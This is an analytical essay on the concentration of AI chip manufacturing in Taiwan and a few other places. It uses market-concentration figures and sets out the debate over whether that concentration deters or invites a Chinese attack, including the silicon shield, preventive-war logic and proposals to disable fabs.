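# How the Concentration of Chipmaking Shapes the Incentives of States, AI Developers and AI Systems

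## How AI chips are made and how few places make them

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, chiefly in Taiwan, and prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The industry became this concentrated over about three decades because every step of chipmaking rewards scale and specialisation. Concentration gave buyers cheaper and faster chips, but it also means that a war, an earthquake or one government's decision could cut off the supply for almost everyone at once. States, AI developers and perhaps AI systems themselves have reasons to act on this vulnerability, and some of those reasons could make conflict more likely.

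A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips to other companies' designs. Leading-edge chips come from the newest generations of manufacturing process. The industry labels those generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. OECD's *The chip landscape* explains that marketing strongly influences the labels below about 14 nm. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one stops the rest of the chain.

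### One chip, from quartz to data centre

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Smelters turn the quartz into silicon metal in electric furnaces, mostly in places where electricity is cheap. Akimitsu (2026), a survey of the whole supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts China's share of silicon metal at 87 per cent. Most of that metal goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels, and the companies that refine it to chip grade are mainly German, American and Japanese, so the figure overstates China's control over chips. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon, draw it into a single crystal and saw the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across. Five firms sell about 90 per cent of the world's wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. The wafer makers' crucibles need exceptionally pure quartz, most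 of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

Nvidia sells about 86 per cent of AI processors but owns no chip factories. Its engineers lay out the circuits with design software and send the finished design to TSMC to be made. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold 74 per cent of the market for that software. Google, Amazon and others also design AI chips, which reduces Nvidia's dominance in design but does not spread out the manufacturing. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with TSMC, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

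The fab copies the design onto the wafer with light. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The machine fires a laser at about fifty thousand droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and is steered by mirrors instead of lenses. When it reaches the wafer, it alters a light-sensitive coating in the pattern of the circuit. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, and it depends on companies that no one could quickly replace. In Germany, Zeiss polishes the mirrors and Trumpf builds the laser, while ASML's subsidiary Cymer works on the light source in San Diego. Production therefore depends on a few firms in three countries, and any one of them could hold it up.

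Exposure is one step in a cycle that the fab repeats for each layer of the chip. The fab lays down a film, coats it, exposes it, etches away part of it and measures the result. A leading-edge wafer spends months in the fab. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) count as many as 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment.

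TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung of South Korea with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). This was a record share for TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* also shows TSMC's share rising, from 69 per cent at the end of 2024 to 73 in early 2026. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts a lower share for TSMC, 44 per cent in 2026, because it also counts companies that make their own non-memory chips, such as Intel. Neither measure isolates AI processors, which come mostly from TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines, and TrendForce reports that those lines are fully booked.

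A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it. Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). TSMC also makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's newest stacks, the chip that connects the memory to the processor.

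Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working AI chip. Before this step, neither the fab's finished processor nor the memory maker's finished stack can run a model. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this packaging. Its method, called CoWoS, mounts the parts side by side on a shared layer of very fine wiring. The parts have become too large for ordinary methods. According to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed nobody else could. He also said that versions nine and fourteen times as large were in development.

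Last, manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers, with power supplies, networking and cooling. Taiwanese companies also lead this step, among them Hon Hai (Foxconn), Asustek and Wistron. But an assembly plant is far easier to set up than a fab, and these companies already run plants in several countries. The servers then go to data centres worldwide.

### Measuring how concentrated each step is

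Economists put steps like these on one scale with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each seller's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten sellers scores 1,000. American competition authorities treat any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce that score.

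In packaging, TSMC's 90 per cent share alone contributes 90² = 8,100. The remaining 10 per cent can add at most 10² = 100, so small firms barely affect the total. By this measure, the market is as concentrated as one with 1.2 equal sellers. Memory scores 4,174, which matches shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent (3,249 + 484 + 441) and is equivalent to 2.4 equal sellers. With the shares for the second quarter of 2026, the score falls to about 3,900 because Samsung has gained on the leader.

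Akimitsu applies the index to the whole chain, with values as of July 2026. A dash marks steps for which only a leading share is available.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
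| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI processors | 86% (one firm) | – |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | 70% (top five firms) | – |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (top five firms) | – |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | – |

The companies that sell AI models get most of the attention from competition authorities, but they are the least concentrated part of the chain. Concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. Some rows are less comparable than the common scale suggests. A top-five share is a weak guide to concentration, since five wafer makers splitting 90 per cent of the market evenly would score only 1,620. The mineral rows count countries where the others count firms, so gallium's 9,804 measures one government's reach over several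 companies.

A high score also doesn't show whether a buyer would be hurt more by higher prices or by lost supply. Akimitsu looks at the input's share of the product's cost. If that share is θ, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add a tenth of one per cent, too little for anyone to notice. But if no gallium arrives, a fab that needs it cannot make the chip. For most of these inputs, losing supply is therefore a much greater danger than a price rise.

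### Firm, country and site

Three different things can be scarce at a chokepoint, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

When few *firms* sell a product, buyers are exposed to the seller's terms. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that TSMC's lead has given it growing power over its customers, and that its managers asserted this power more openly than before on their October 2026 earnings call. Zeng had already reported a rise of more than 5 per cent in TSMC's wafer prices that March. TSMC's factories abroad, such as those in Arizona, do not reduce this exposure, because the seller is the same.

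When only a few countries make a product, buyers depend on what governments do. A government can license or ban exports, as China has with gallium, and an enemy can blockade a producing country's ports. Measuring concentration by firm misses this exposure. High-bandwidth memory has three makers and a concentration index of about 3,900, but two of the three are South Korean. When the makers are grouped by the country of their head office, South Korea's 83 per cent share alone adds 6,889 to the index. The gap is larger for frontier AI developers, which Akimitsu finds score around 490 by firm and about 5,500 by country, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

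When production is concentrated at a few sites, an earthquake, a fire or a long power cut is enough to disrupt supply. The OECD's database lists only 48 fabs worldwide that can make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 20 nm, and 96 per cent of those make nothing else. About three quarters of all chipmaking capacity is in China and East Asia, which Varas and colleagues describe as a region of high seismic activity. Politically friendly countries are exposed too. In the clearest recent case, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in September 2024, and the quartz mines there stopped work until October. Wafer makers had enough stock to get through the stoppage.

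### Where the 92 per cent comes from

The most repeated statistic in this field is that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The table above gives it as a figure for 2025, but the source for that row dates from 2021. The number comes from Varas and colleagues, who in April 2021 placed 92 per cent of capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8 per cent in South Korea. Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* dates the underlying data to 2019, and the trade association SIA (2021) gives the same year for the companion claim that the United States made no logic chips of this class. Such chips were still new in 2019, when, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), they took up less than 5 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity.

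Later counts put Taiwan's share lower, and the figure depends on which process generations are included. SIA gave Taiwan 69 per cent and South Korea 31 per cent of logic below 10 nm in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. The United States still had no share, apparently because the process Intel had renamed "Intel 7" was still counted as 10 nm. For 2023, TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68 per cent of foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and below, but nearly 80 per cent in the generations that use EUV, Evertiq reported. TrendForce expected the 68 per cent share to fall to 60 per cent by 2027.

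The most recent count, the OECD's for September 2025, covers logic chips below 20 nm and includes fabs that companies run for their own products. It puts monthly capacity at 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China (converted to the older 200-millimetre size). The 48 fabs average 72,000 wafers each, or about 3.5 million together, so Taiwan has roughly 45 per cent of the total. Planned additions are larger in the United States (0.62 million) than in Taiwan (0.47 million), and SemiMedia cites a TrendForce estimate that the United States will have about 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2030. These figures should be treated with caution, because the OECD warns that commercial databases tend to overstate how much of a fab's capacity runs its newest process.

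The 92 per cent figure for Taiwan's share is out of date. Taiwan's share is about 45 per cent for a broad class of modern logic chips, and in 2023 it was nearly 80 per cent for the generations that matter to AI. Its share of AI processors themselves is probably higher still, given who makes and packages them.

### Why a fab is hard to copy

Chipmaking is so profitable and so exposed that others have reason to build rival fabs. Some are doing so, but the cost deters most of the rest. TSMC alone plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and two established foundries, UMC of Taiwan and the US-based GlobalFoundries, chose years ago not to compete at the leading edge. Varas and colleagues estimated that making all its own chips would cost the United States more than a trillion dollars over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives.

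Building a fab also takes time, even for TSMC, the company that does it best. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028. That is about a year and a half in a place where TSMC, unlike a newcomer, has built before and has trained staff and suppliers close by.

Know-how is the hardest part of chipmaking to buy. A leading-edge chip goes through about a thousand operations, and an error in any of them can ruin it. If each operation succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of chips would survive all thousand. At 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent would. Real defects are not spread so evenly, but a fraction of a per cent in reliability still decides whether a factory makes money. Engineers gain that fraction over years by adjusting thousands of machine settings that affect one another, often by recognising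 a fault they have met before. Much of what they learn is never written down, so a factory loses it when its teams leave.

Samsung is the best evidence that machines alone are not enough. It buys the same EUV machines from ASML and has ample money and decades of experience, but in 2026 its foundry's main task was still to raise the share of working chips from its 2 nm process, according to Counterpoint Research. Leaders can still lose ground, though. Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC had its first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In memory, SK Hynix told investors that its advantages "cannot be replicated in a short period of time", but its share fell from 64 to 50 per cent within a year. Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 per cent, helped by its risky decision to use a newer memory process than its rivals, as 박 (2026)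 describes in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. But Samsung was already a giant in memory, so it is a poor model for a country starting from nothing.

### Stock, flow and incentives

If every leading-edge fab closed tomorrow, data centres would keep running on the stock of chips already installed. The closure would cut off the flow of new chips delivered each year, so the stock would shrink as owners retired old ones.

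A halt in chip deliveries would end the growth in computing power, and in AI that growth is large. Suppose deliveries of computing power double every year and nothing breaks. Then each year's deliveries roughly equal everything delivered before, so a one-year halt would leave the world with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. Retirement complicates this estimate a little. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. But that loss comes largely from the arrival of better chips. If none arrived, owners would keep their old chips running until they failed, and those chips would be worth more than before.

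Every advanced production line is full at present, so no other producer could make up for a lost fab. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei told TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026 that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" and that restrictions were everywhere. Chipmaking equipment was also short, which its makers blamed on missing components from their own suppliers. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in October TSMC saw no sign of weaker demand, even after checking its customers' finances and power supplies, and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The company's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. Its newest lines grow faster, and Wei expected 2 nm output to double in 2027, but he would not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

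Many actors therefore have an incentive to do something about this dependence. An actor has an incentive to take a step when that step would serve its goals better than the alternatives, given what it expects others to do. An AI system can have an incentive in this sense whether or not it has feelings, because the term means only that an outcome would serve whatever goal the system pursues. An actor with an incentive to take a step may still not take it, because actors misread their interests and people within one government or company want different things.

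An actor's incentives, statements and actions can differ, as TSMC shows. TSMC gains when customers believe that nobody can replace it, so Wei had reason to call its South Korean competitor's plan to catch up within ten years "totally a pipe dream", whether or not that was true. He also had reason to describe demand as insatiable either way. TSMC's spending is better evidence of demand, since a company that privately doubted the demand would be wasting tens of billions of dollars by building for it. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026.

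## Whether Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack or invites one

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, and Chinese law allows "non-peaceful means" to prevent its formal independence. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has mostly declined to say whether it would fight for the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Some analysts think Taiwan's chip industry deters China from attacking, while others think AI's dependence on Taiwanese chips has given China a new reason to attack.

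### The two claims in the silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack. It combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that China holds back because attacking would mean losing its own supply of chips. The second is that the United States would fight to keep its supply, and that China holds back because it expects this.

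The phrase "silicon shield" goes back to an article by Craig Addison in the *International Herald Tribune* in September 2000. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, summarizes the early argument as a comparison with Kuwait's oil, which was so important that the United States would intervene to protect it. China's own dependence entered the argument later. Kuwait is an awkward precedent, though, because its oil was one of the things Iraq wanted, and it helped bring an American-led army to the rescue in 1991 only after Iraq had invaded.

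China depends heavily on foreign chips. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2023) put China's chip imports at over $400 billion and its self-sufficiency at about 16 per cent, against an official target of 70 per cent by 2025. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) put self-sufficiency at only 6 per cent for 2020, probably because it left out foreign-owned factories in China. These figures cover all kinds of chips from all countries, so they overstate what China would lose if Taiwan alone stopped producing.

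It is much harder to show that this dependence has restrained anyone. China has not invaded since the Communist victory in 1949, and Taiwan's chip industry has been important for only about the last third of that time, so something else prevented an invasion before then and may still be doing so. Some Chinese commentators treat the fabs as a prize. McKinney and the online magazine Domino Theory both cite the economist Chen Wenling, who argued in 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. But Chen does not make policy, and neither source offers evidence of how Xi Jinping, China's leader, weighs the fabs.

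The United States also has a stake in Taiwan's chip industry. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country set on winning the AI race cannot let its chief rival control the industry behind it.

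But the United States may want Taiwan's chips and still be unwilling to fight for them. Brookings (2026) sees signs that some American policymakers doubt they could defeat an invasion, and cites the 2025 National Security Strategy, which acknowledges that American forces cannot deter China in the region without allies. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that a great-power war would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would. A war to protect the fabs would also probably stop them from working.

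The United States has tried to reduce its reliance on Taiwan's chips. Congress provided $52.7 billion for domestic chipmaking in 2022, and in September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Taiwan should move half of its advanced chipmaking to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused. Asia Times linked the refusal to a belief among Taiwanese people that the world's reliance on their chips helps protect them.

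### The argument that the shield is becoming a target

Taiwan's fabs would attract an attack if China had little to lose from a halt in their production and its rival had a great deal to lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China is moving toward having little to lose.

Their argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Many American policymakers believe AGI could arrive within a few years and give a decisive advantage to the country that has it first. Chinese leaders may not believe this, but if they came to, and thought they were losing, they would look for ways to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's.

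American AI is most vulnerable in its hardware. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute the American lead largely to better chips, nearly all of which come from Taiwan. Export controls have kept most of those chips from Chinese developers, and DeepSeek, one of the strongest, delayed a model because it lacked computing power. A halt in Taiwan's production would therefore hurt China less than it once would have, while the United States would lose the chips its lead depends on. McKinney had made part of this argument eight months earlier, writing that the more chips the United States withholds from China in peacetime, the smaller the shock when war cuts off the rest.

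The opportunity is also temporary. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States could achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. An attack on Taiwan would do great harm to American AI until then and less afterward, so a government that wanted to do this harm would have reason to act early. Several important political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

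Domino Theory reaches a similar conclusion by comparing American and Chinese spending. It reports that five American cloud companies expected to invest $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, almost ten times as much as their Chinese competitors. If that gap keeps widening, China's chance to use Taiwan's position against the United States shrinks every year.

The weakest step in this argument is the idea that stopping the fabs would erase the American lead. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 per cent and China's at 15, though it treats both figures as uncertain. Chips already installed would keep running, so if deliveries stopped for both countries, the lead of about five to one would remain, and China could narrow it only with chips it made itself. Huawei, its main supplier, made roughly 200,000 AI chips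 in 2025, according to Domino Theory, a small fraction of what American companies install. An attack would give China time, but how much that helped would depend on how fast its own chipmaking grew.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A government starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker if it waits. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting would. Fearon asked why governments that know this still fight. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which the side growing weaker cannot trust the side growing stronger to keep a bargain after the balance of power has shifted.

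Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether it won or not. The declining state would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only 30 per cent in ten years.

War today: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

War in ten years: 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

The rising state could promise its rival a lasting share worth 55. The declining state would prefer that to the 50 it expects from fighting, and the rising state would keep 45, more than the 30 it could expect from a war today (0.4 × 100 − 10). But in ten years the rising state will have no reason to concede more than 20, because its rival could get no more by fighting. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks now. The rising state could prevent the war only by immediately handing over something worth at least 30 that it could not take back.

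In Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's scenario, China is the declining state and American AI causes the decline. To remove the danger, the United States would have to promise never to use an AI advantage to coerce China, over Taiwan or anything else. Nobody could enforce that promise, and a later president could drop it. Selling chips to China is one of the few concessions that would be hard to reverse, because delivered chips are hard to take back, but export controls rule out much of that trade.

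The theory fits this case imperfectly because the balance in AI may be moving in America's favour while the military balance around Taiwan has been moving in China's. McKinney and Harris reported that a Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. Those figures may not be realistic, but a state whose armed forces are gaining on its rivals' usually has reason to wait. China would have a preventive motive to attack only if its leaders expected American AI to reverse that military trend.

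### Both arguments in one inequality

The shield and target arguments can share one simple model. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. China attacks if

P + A > W + L

P is the political value to China's leaders of taking Taiwan now instead of leaving the question open. A is the relative gain in AI from halting American supply, or from capturing working fabs if that were possible. W is the expected harm from war, including the chance of losing it, and L is the value of the chips China would lose. The original shield argument depends on L being large and on American intervention raising W. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that L is falling and A is rising.

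| Policy or change | Terms it moves | China's incentive to attack |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | L falls and A rises | Stronger |
| Growth of China's own chipmaking | L falls, and A rises because Chinese production would continue while Taiwan's stopped | Stronger, unless China catches up and no longer fears losing the race |
| New fabs in the United States | A falls once they can work without Taiwan, but W may fall if Washington becomes less willing to fight | Could go either way |
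| Weapons for Taiwan | W rises | Weaker |
| American assurances that it does not support Taiwanese independence | P falls | Weaker |
| Plans to disable the fabs during an invasion | L rises and the gain from capture disappears | Weaker, unless China's aim is to halt American supply |

Suppose that P is 50, W is 80 and L is 20, and that A is zero because nobody yet cares much about AI. China does not attack, because P + A is 50 and W + L is 100. If export controls then cut L to 5 and the AI race raises A to 15, the totals become 65 and 85. China still does not attack, but the margin has shrunk from 50 to 20. A political crisis that added 30 to P would now lead China to attack (95 against 85), though it would not have done so before the changes to L and A (80 against 100). Chips can therefore affect whether China attacks even if no leader would start a war over chips alone.

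A window of opportunity does not by itself cause a war, because a Chinese leader who could attack now could also attack in five years. In the model, if P stays the same, attacking now is better only if waiting would reduce A by more than it would reduce W and L together. China has reason to expect both W and L to fall as its armed forces improve and its own chipmaking grows. The case for attacking early therefore depends on a very large and short-lived A, or on a belief that American AI will soon give the United States enough of a military advantage to make W rise.

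### How much chips weigh beside politics

Most critics of both arguments think P and W are far larger than the two chip terms. In *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast episode about McKinney and Harris's article, Cliff (2022) says that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of its economy. A war would probably end that trade, and other countries might impose embargoes too. Cliff considers the destruction of Taiwan's and China's chip industries relatively minor next to these losses. Bloomberg Economics, cited by the Lowy Institute, estimates that a war would cost the world $10 trillion.

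Cliff also doubts that outsiders can quantify P. China already trades with Taiwan and invests there almost freely, so formal unification would bring it few new material benefits. The value of unification is nearly all symbolic, and the leader who achieved it could expect to be remembered as a national hero. If China's leaders believed they were losing Taiwan permanently, he argues, they would accept almost any loss to prevent it. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly judged in 2023 that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage.

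McKinney replies that China wanted unification long before the chip industry existed, so that wish cannot explain why it has not already invaded. On this account, China has held back because it expected to lose more than it would gain, and chips now add to both the expected losses and the expected gains. The reply is sound, but it does not show that chips add much to either. If Cliff is right that they add little, they could change the decision only when the political gains and the losses from war were already nearly equal. A crisis over Taiwan's status could make them so.

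Hsiao writes that Chinese regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. She argues that a government that wanted Taiwan for its fabs would be unlikely to cut its AI industry off from them. This is good evidence against a plan to capture the fabs. It is much weaker evidence against a plan to halt American supply, because a government that expected Taiwan's output to stop would also want its companies to manage without it. China may also simply be protecting itself from further American controls.

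It is also doubtful whether Chinese leaders see AI as a race that one side will win for good. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledged in 2025 that Beijing might consider the excitement over AGI overblown, since it seemed more interested in using AI in fields such as robotics. In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed that AI safety measures were important, then planned official talks on AI for that September. China evidently takes powerful AI seriously enough to negotiate about it, but that does not mean its leaders believe that an American victory is close and that only a war could prevent it.

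### Whether China could use captured fabs

An invader who took the fabs intact would still need foreign suppliers to run them. The machines need parts and servicing from the Dutch company ASML and its German suppliers, the design software is mostly American, and many specialty chemicals come from Japan. The governments of these countries would presumably cut off an occupied Taiwan. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, had this dependence in mind when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

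Pham and Scholten argue that ordinary trade is a poor guarantee of peace. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large trade with Europe, and afterwards redirected its energy exports at a manageable cost. Conquest can even be profitable when the territory holds resources the invader can extract, which is why Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. A chip fab is different because most of what makes it valuable is in other countries. Pham and Scholten call this interdependence a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They think it protects Taiwan better than TSMC could alone, because China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make everything it needed in Taiwan.

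*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study by Pham and Scholten, tests the theory on international crises. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, in this case escalation. Pham and Scholten conclude that trade through complex supply chains generally makes escalation less likely, and that bringing production home can make it more likely.

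The finding only partly supports the shield. A comparison of past crises can show a pattern without showing that supply chains caused it, and governments that trade in this way may have had other reasons to avoid war, such as shared alliances. No past crisis involved a good as concentrated as leading-edge chips, so the study relies on a separate case study for Taiwan. The theory is also mainly about conquest for gain, so it applies less to an attacker who wanted to keep chips from the United States and would not mind if the captured fabs stood idle.

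Under this theory, export controls threaten peace, because each new restriction gives China another reason to replace foreign suppliers, and the more of them it replaces, the less it would lose by attacking. Pham and Scholten want narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected the greatest danger in the next two or three years might prefer to hold back Chinese technology now and accept a weaker deterrent later.

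### The "broken nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris's 2021 paper "Broken Nest" proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, rather than leave their fate to foreign suppliers. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris thought that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so the threat of defeat was becoming a weaker deterrent. They argued that threatening to make victory worthless might still deter China, without requiring the United States to risk a war between nuclear powers.

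China might not believe the threat without a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. The United States would plan to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers, and Taiwan could aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland. McKinney and Harris found a precedent in Sweden, which threatened to destroy its own iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. They also proposed that the United States state plainly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China's leaders would not fear that waiting meant losing the island.

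Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answered that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that her objection implied buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. His answer is strongest if the invasion itself wrecks the fabs. If the fabs survived, destroying them would be an additional loss, and Taiwan would bear much of it.

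That gives Taiwan reason to hesitate, and a threat is weaker if the enemy expects hesitation. Yadav and Reason, who examined Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that China would believe a threat to destroy the fabs. They add that carrying it out could damage Taiwanese morale and leave the United States with less material reason to launch a counter-offensive. The proposal therefore supports the argument that China would lose by attacking, but gives less reason to expect the United States to fight for its chip supply. Yadav and Reason consider quiet sabotage of key equipment more credible than demolition.

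Other critics think the threat is unnecessary because the fabs would stop without foreign support. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, said that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it would lay no golden eggs. McKinney thinks this reassurance comes close to inviting an attack. He argues that Chinese engineers, given enough time, would probably learn to run the machines well enough, as they have with an older generation of lithography equipment.

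Chip production in Taiwan could also be stopped without destroying the factories. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had rehearsed doing so. Taiwan's leaders would find a remote shutdown easier to accept than blowing up their most valuable industry, and McKinney thinks that involving the Dutch makes the threat more credible. But the command would have to reach the machines, and before invading, China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. McKinney judged Taiwan's backup satellite service inadequate for relaying the command.

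All these plans are designed for an invader who wants working fabs. In Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's scenario, China wants to stop chips from reaching the United States, and the Taiwanese or the Dutch would do that for it if they disabled the machines. Taiwan would therefore need to know what an attacker wanted before it could tell whether threatening to disable them helped.

### Blockade and quarantine

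China could also pressure Taiwan without landing an army. In a blockade, its navy and air force would use force to close Taiwan's ports and airspace, which international law treats as an act of war. In a quarantine, coast guard ships would stop and inspect vessels under the pretext of enforcing Chinese law, and let through whatever Beijing chose. China simulated a blockade in large exercises in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei.

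A selective quarantine would avoid much of the silicon shield's deterrent effect. Finished chips are light and can leave by air, so China could let exports continue while it held up other cargo. China would keep its own supply, and Washington would have little reason to fight for chips that were still arriving. China would also gain a way to threaten American AI developers without destroying anything. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) ask whether China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without invading.

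China could be only so selective in a quarantine. Fabs need constant electricity, and Taiwan imports most of the fuel used to generate it, along with many of the gases and chemicals used in chipmaking. To keep chip production going, China would have to let these imports through, which would weaken the pressure on Taiwan. If it stopped them, production would fail, and the quarantine would affect chip supply much as a blockade would.

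Pham and Scholten accept that supply chains are best at deterring full-scale war. They think chokepoints could also discourage milder coercion, but only if governments make clear in advance which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and what China would have to reverse to end it. A quarantine makes this difficult because it could begin with a few inspections and grow slowly, without any single step seeming to justify cutting China off from machines and software.

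### What American dependence does to American policy

How much China expects to lose in a war depends partly on whether it expects the United States to fight. TSMC's investment in America could change that expectation, but analysts disagree about whether it would make the United States more or less willing to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten argue that if the United States could make enough chips at home, it would be less willing to make sacrifices to defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's investment of about a quarter of a trillion dollars in ten American plants could instead give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He suggests that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection, and says that guarding TSMC's factories cannot justify going to war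 with China.

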